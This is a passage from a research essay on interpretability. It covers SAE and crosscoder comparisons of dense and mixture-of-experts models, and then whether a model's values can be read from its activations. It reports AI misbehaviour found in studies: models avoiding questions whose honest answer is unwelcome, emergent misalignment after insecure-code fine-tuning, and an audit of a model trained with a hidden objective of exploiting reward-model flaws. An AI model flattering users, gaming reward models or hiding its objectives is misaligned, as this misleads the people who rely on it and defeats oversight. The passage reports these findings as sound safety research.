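Testing whether easier retrieval changes the features in a dictionary requires comparing networks. Mankash and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of their dense model and of their model in which each expert writes to a private output. The two models had similar losses and nearly the same active computation.

| | Dense | Experts with private outputs | Gap |
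|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the model's own output entries | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.148 |
| Specificity of SAE entries | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.067 |

The SAE closed more than half of the gap. Much of the advantage of private outputs therefore seems to be that readable directions line up with single entries of the vector, so a person can find them without an SAE. The dense model had many of those directions too, but they did not line up with single entries. The remaining gap could mean that the expert model's features are cleaner, but that model was also larger, with 274 million total parameters against the dense model's 104 million.

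*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare a dense model with a standard mixture-of-experts model. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and both were trained on stories, code and scientific text. A crosscoder is an SAE with a single list of strengths and a separate set of directions for each model. An entry belongs mainly to one model if its direction for that model is much longer than its direction for the other.

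The researchers found 18,940 shared entries, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 that belonged mainly to the model with experts. They conclude that experts lead to fewer and more specialised features. However, the entries specific to the expert model were active more often than the shared ones, which is odd for specialised features, and the researchers had not yet examined what the entries meant. Their method also forced some shared entries to point in the same direction in both models, though there is no reason to expect this because separately trained networks have no common set of coordinates. Most importantly, the number of entries unique to a model does not show how much its features interfere.

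*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares gpt-oss-20b, which has experts, with a dense 8-billion-parameter model. The models were released separately and had different training, so any difference between them could have many causes. A brief search found no comparison involving a lookup memory, though it could easily have missed one.

A more informative experiment would use invented facts, so that researchers knew exactly which entities and attributes the networks had to represent. They would train several models of each design (dense, expert and lookup-memory) on the same text until all reached the same prediction loss, because a model with lower loss may simply represent more. Within each design, they would vary the computation allowed per query while keeping total storage fixed.

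They would then train SAEs of several sizes on each model and on a copy with random weights. They would mainly measure how many entries they had to replace to change one attribute in every question format, and how much this disturbed the entity's other attributes and unrelated facts. Readability scores would be of little use. They would also make the same attribute changes with directions found by plain probes, to see which failures came from the SAE.

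A small set of entries that worked in every format would support the shared-store account, while a different set for each format would support copying. If the plain probes showed the same pattern as the SAEs, the pattern would probably be a property of the networks.

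## Can a model's values be read out as its facts can?

People who oversee an AI want to know its values as well as the facts it has learned. Reading out its values could mean finding the information it holds about human values, the values stated in its outputs, or what drives its choices.

Suppose a novelist asks a model to review a manuscript with a dull middle. The model can predict that most writers would want to hear about the problem before publication. This is knowledge about human values, and the model could store it like any other fact. When asked about its own values, the model writes that it puts honesty before pleasing people. But if it can choose which of two manuscripts to review, and it keeps picking the one whose author will like the honest verdict, its choices depend on something its statement left out.

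*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20 language models. Each model saw pairs of questions, picked one and then had to answer it. The researchers estimated how much each of 15 features of a question affected the choice when the others stayed the same. A question whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome rated 310 points lower on the Elo scale used in chess, which means models would pick it only about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question at the baseline level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately, but all 20 avoided such questions.

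### Pointing an AI at a concept

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that people could align an AI if they could read and edit its world-model (what it knows), even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. They could look for the concept they want the AI to care about and fine-tune the AI to pursue it. Or they could discard everything except the world-model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, so that any goals the old AI had would not carry over.

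Ruthenis suspects that people are too inconsistent to have precise values, so he also suggests concepts other than "human values". One is corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Another is "do what I mean", the faithful translation of an instruction into the AI's own concepts.

The proposal avoids reading the AI's existing goals because Ruthenis sees no reason for them to share a format. He expects concepts to share one because many components need access to them. A goal or a rule of thumb would take its inputs in that format, but its internal workings could be entirely ad hoc, so researchers would have to decode each one separately. He thinks plans might have a consistent format, since an AI has to reread its earlier ones, but that format could be harder to decode and might differ between systems.

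A commenter objects that two agents could share every concept and still pursue very different ends. Ruthenis agrees that knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want paperclips, and says this is why the proposal includes training or building an agent to care about the chosen concept. But somebody would still have to check that the new agent pursues that concept and not something that resembled it in training. That check requires evidence about what drives the agent's choices, and the proposal was meant to work without such evidence.

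### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why people can't simply tell an AI what they value. Most of what people value is something they infer and cannot observe directly. They see a smile, but they care whether the person is happy. Wentworth models a person as someone who picks the action *a* that maximises

*E*[*u*(*Z*) | *a*]

where *Z* stands for the inferred, or latent, variables in the person's world-model, and *u* is how much the person values each state of them. The person wants *Z* itself to be good but can act only on estimates of *Z*.

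In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world with an ongoing genocide as highly as a peaceful one if the pictures leave the genocide out. If the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, people rank that world low, and the AI may learn that they want genocides kept out of the news. If people ranked the AI's actions instead, they would have to foresee all the consequences. They might also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern person would with genetic engineering.

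The AI therefore needs to know what *Z* corresponds to in the world or in its own world-model, and sometimes *Z* corresponds to nothing. For example, a person might value the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it adopts this person's world-model, but what the person values may not be defined in the AI's own.

Wentworth also points out that even a perfect reasoner's behaviour is not enough to determine what it values. We cannot tell from a person's choices how much she cares about people those choices cannot affect. Inferring an AI's values from its behaviour has the same problem. If a model has only ever sorted email, we have not observed what it would do with control of a power grid.

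### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Ruthenis's answer to the pointers problem relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many useful concepts reflect structure in the world, so different minds learning about the same world will arrive at roughly the same ones. "Tree" is a good candidate for such a concept because any observer who examines one tree learns something about other trees.

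Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable Λ must account for the whole connection between the observations:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses, exactly when hers can also be worked out from either observation alone:

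Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Alice can determine the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one chunk by examining another. Her concept must be recoverable from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone because Bob could use either one as his latent variable. The guarantee holds approximately if the conditions do.

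Variables that meet both conditions do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The exact bias explains the whole connection between the two batches, but neither batch is enough to determine it exactly. Either batch is usually enough to tell which side is more common, but that does not explain the whole connection. Values may have the same problem. Two observers who had watched a woman for years might agree that she prefers honesty to flattery but disagree about how much she would flatter a friend to spare his feelings.

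The theorem also leaves open how easy the translation is. It guarantees that Bob's variables determine Alice's concept, but the concept could be a complicated function of thousands of them, with no direction or location of its own in Bob's network.

Several commenters on Ruthenis's essay doubt that values are among the concepts that translate. One is optimistic about translating the concept of a chair but not "human values", or even "humans" if that concept has to cover cases such as uploaded minds. Another points out that a concept translates only if it has a natural form, the AI devotes enough capacity to learning it faithfully, and people can understand it. The commenter who expects an AI to hold several rough copies of a human concept adds that training affects which versions it learns, so people cannot simply look for good goals in any finished AI.

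Ruthenis grants that "human values" may be this muddled but expects corrigibility and "do what I mean" to be more definite. Another commenter says the essay depends on values being a natural abstraction, and contrasts this with the thesis that value is complex and fragile. Ruthenis rejects the contrast because human psychology is also complex and fragile, in the sense that a small error can ruin a prediction, and he still expects advanced AIs to learn it. His argument makes it plausible that the AI will know what people value, but gives no reason to expect one clean concept that people could find and use as a target.

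Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* relies less on finding values. A commenter warns that an accurate model of the world has to include the agents in it, and that some of those simulated agents might try to influence the people running the model. Ruthenis's simplest remedy is to leave agents out of the training data and build a model of, say, biology. But a world-model that has never represented an agent would hardly contain a concept of what people want, so it could not supply the target his earlier essay requires.

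A readable world-model could also be less useful. Ruthenis argues that readable world-models are possible because people can understand their own. A commenter on the agenda replies that much expertise, such as a scientist's sense of which experiments are worth doing, is opaque even to the person who has it. The commenter guesses, with huge uncertainty, that if people understood GPT-10's world-model only as well as they understand their own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6.

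### From one answer to many choices

Training can reward a fact directly because the fact has a short answer. After "The capital of France is", the loss falls if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability. A value has no such answer, and rewarding the sentence "I value honesty" mainly teaches the model to produce that sentence. The weight the model gives to honesty shows only across many choices where honesty conflicts with something else.

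Researchers often summarise such choices with a utility model. They show a model pairs of outcomes, record which it picks and fit a number *u* to each outcome. In the version that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues used, leaving out a correction for the order of the options,

probability of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(*u*(B) − *u*(A)))

If the fitted numbers also predict new choices, the choices are coherent, but this does not show that the network stores the numbers. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a network that stores a separate answer for each pair could be just as coherent as one that stores ten utilities. An edit would distinguish the two, because changing one stored utility could affect all nine comparisons that involve the outcome, while changing one stored answer would affect only that pair.

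Elhelo and colleagues found that dense models store facts partly by question format. If values work the same way, the ranking a model reveals in pairwise questions may not govern what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or funding different policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the rest.

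They then gave each model writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the prompts. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the panel could detect a change in quality.

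| Entry whose win rate is shown | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranked high | Success funds one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | No such encouragement | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse, but their own rankings did not reliably affect quality. A coherent ranking in one format can therefore fail to predict effort in another. The rankings could still be meaningful. A translator who prefers dogs to cats may work equally hard for a charity that helps either, and a model trained always to do its best might too. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so some consequences do affect how well a model works.

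*Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that in a different kind of task, one that led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. A preference may affect the decision to continue more easily than it affects the quality of an essay, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

The answer format can determine whether a model seems consistent. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They ranked the values from these answers and again from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both settings. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer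 "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons. When models could also give those answers to the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, so the last result partly reflects how few decisive answers remained. The first result is more worrying for anyone who relies on forced choices, because it suggests that forcing a choice can make indifference look like a preference. Telling a model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and in the Claude models it made the match worse. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask.

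Choices with consequences are better evidence, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made the models do the tasks they picked. They found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Some preferences, such as a dislike of real-estate work, had no obvious source in training. When tedious and creative tasks were matched for output length, models chose the shorter version more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words. Nearly all the models preferred questions the researchers had designed to elicit what models write when free to write anything. The researchers call this "leisure", though a model that merely favours its most probable kind of text might make the same choices.

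### A direction that predicts choices

If a network computes how favourable each option is before it chooses, researchers might be able to read that directly. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from the model's activations *x*:

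predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

The researchers call the direction *w* the preference vector. Its predictions on new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics excluded from the probe's training.

The direction also affected Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with strong steering against it to 99% with strong steering toward it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

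A probe might achieve all this by detecting types of task that the model happens to avoid, such as harmful requests. To test this, the researchers prompted Gemma to adopt an evil persona and compared the probe's scores for harmful and benign tasks. They did the same with a probe trained on a separate network that encodes a text's content.

| Average score for harmful tasks minus score for benign ones | Default assistant | Evil persona |
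|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's activations reversed its ranking. The direction therefore seems to track how favourable a task is to whichever persona is active. It gives the model's evaluation of an option but not the reasons for it. To find out whether honesty or kindness matters more to the model, a researcher would still have to score many cases where the two conflict.

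The direction that tracks preferences also separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it can override refusals, so it does not match a single recognisable value. Gilg and colleagues found other directions, at right angles to it, that also track preferences.

The probe transferred only partly to other personas. The evil persona's utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the default assistant's (−0.15), but the predictions of the assistant's probe correlated with them at +0.24. This positive correlation is evidence of some shared machinery, though the probe explains only about 6% of the variation. None of the steering methods the researchers tried worked in Qwen. When they fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, instead of prompting it to act like one, probes did not transfer between it and the default assistant in either direction. This failure matters for oversight because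 a probe trained on a well-behaved model would be most useful if it still worked after training had gone wrong.

### Directions for character traits

Persona vectors are more specific. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of a trait. They prompt a model to show the trait and to suppress it, then subtract the average activations:

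*v* = average with the trait − average without it

Adding a multiple of *v* to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025), which introduced the method, also tested whether it could detect changes caused by fine-tuning. Models that fine-tuning had shifted further along a trait's vector displayed more of that trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along the vectors for other traits also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86. A shift along the "evil" vector is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but weaker evidence that the change is in evil rather than another bad trait.

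Narrow training can cause such a shift. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests that a general shift toward "evil" is a more efficient solution than learning to write insecure code as a separate habit. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector *b* to the residual stream. If *b* is a multiple of the persona vector *v* (*b* = α*v*), fine-tuning is equivalent to steering.

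*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after the narrow training, and found related features. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could predict which models would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

These results are the best evidence that something like a value can be shared across contexts, because a single direction affects answers about code, history and personal advice. That resembles the shared-store account, but here sharing reduces how much training has to change the model, and none of these experiments varied retrieval cost. The directions also form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B could still steer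 the finished model.

But not all behaviour spreads this way. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes 120 models that researchers fine-tuned with different prompt prefixes. Behaviour learned after the prefix "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other contexts. The further a prefix had moved the model's activations from its default persona's before fine-tuning, the less the learned behaviour spread. A researcher who examined only the default persona could therefore miss behaviour that training had tied to an unusual context.

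Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence that a trait is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the usual method could not extract a direction from a model, the direction could be recovered from a related, fine-tuned version of it. The paper also reports that steering two traits at once sometimes made them interfere with each other, but only in pairs where the model naturally expressed neither trait.

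### Looking for a hidden objective

The most realistic test is to give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

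Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it, but it could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

The audit shows that people can sometimes find out what drives a model's choices, but the successful teams combined several kinds of evidence rather than reading the objective from one place. The training documents also discussed the objective's unusual topic at length, which gave the teams something distinctive to search for. An objective that arose gradually in ordinary training might have no such documents. A feature about reward models could also reflect the model's knowledge of them as well as its goal.

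### Which kind of separability matters

Reading a model's values reliably would not require each value to have its own place in the weights. Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although no single location held either concept. Honesty could likewise affect a model's choices through many weights and still be readable from its activations.

To be readable, a value needs a direction, or a small group of directions, that other concepts do not disturb. The direction should also match one recognisable idea. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector predicts choices well, but it combines everything that makes an option attractive, so it cannot show whether a model helped someone out of kindness or to earn approval. Persona vectors have recognisable names, but their correlations with other traits suggest that they overlap.

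Researchers also need to be able to change one value without changing the others, if only to check the reading. Suppose a probe's honesty score rises whenever a model tells the truth. The probe might be detecting honesty, or it might be detecting the model's belief that somebody will check the answer. If strengthening the direction the probe reads makes the model more honest when nobody will check, and leaves its kindness and caution unchanged, it becomes much more likely that the probe is detecting honesty.

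Even a clean direction for a value would be of limited use if the model relied on it only in some contexts. Checking this would require testing different answer formats, personas and kinds of task, including tasks where acting on the value has a drawback. For facts, Elhelo and colleagues could test six formats and compare the answers with a known truth. For honesty, there is no complete list of situations where it might matter, and no known truth to compare the answers with.

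More efficient retrieval may do little to help read out a model's values. Lookup tables and external stores put facts in identifiable places, but reading values needs that kind of separability least. These methods also need something in the text to trigger a lookup, such as a name or a request for a date. When a novelist asks for a review, no phrase in the request marks where the model will have to choose between honesty and flattery.
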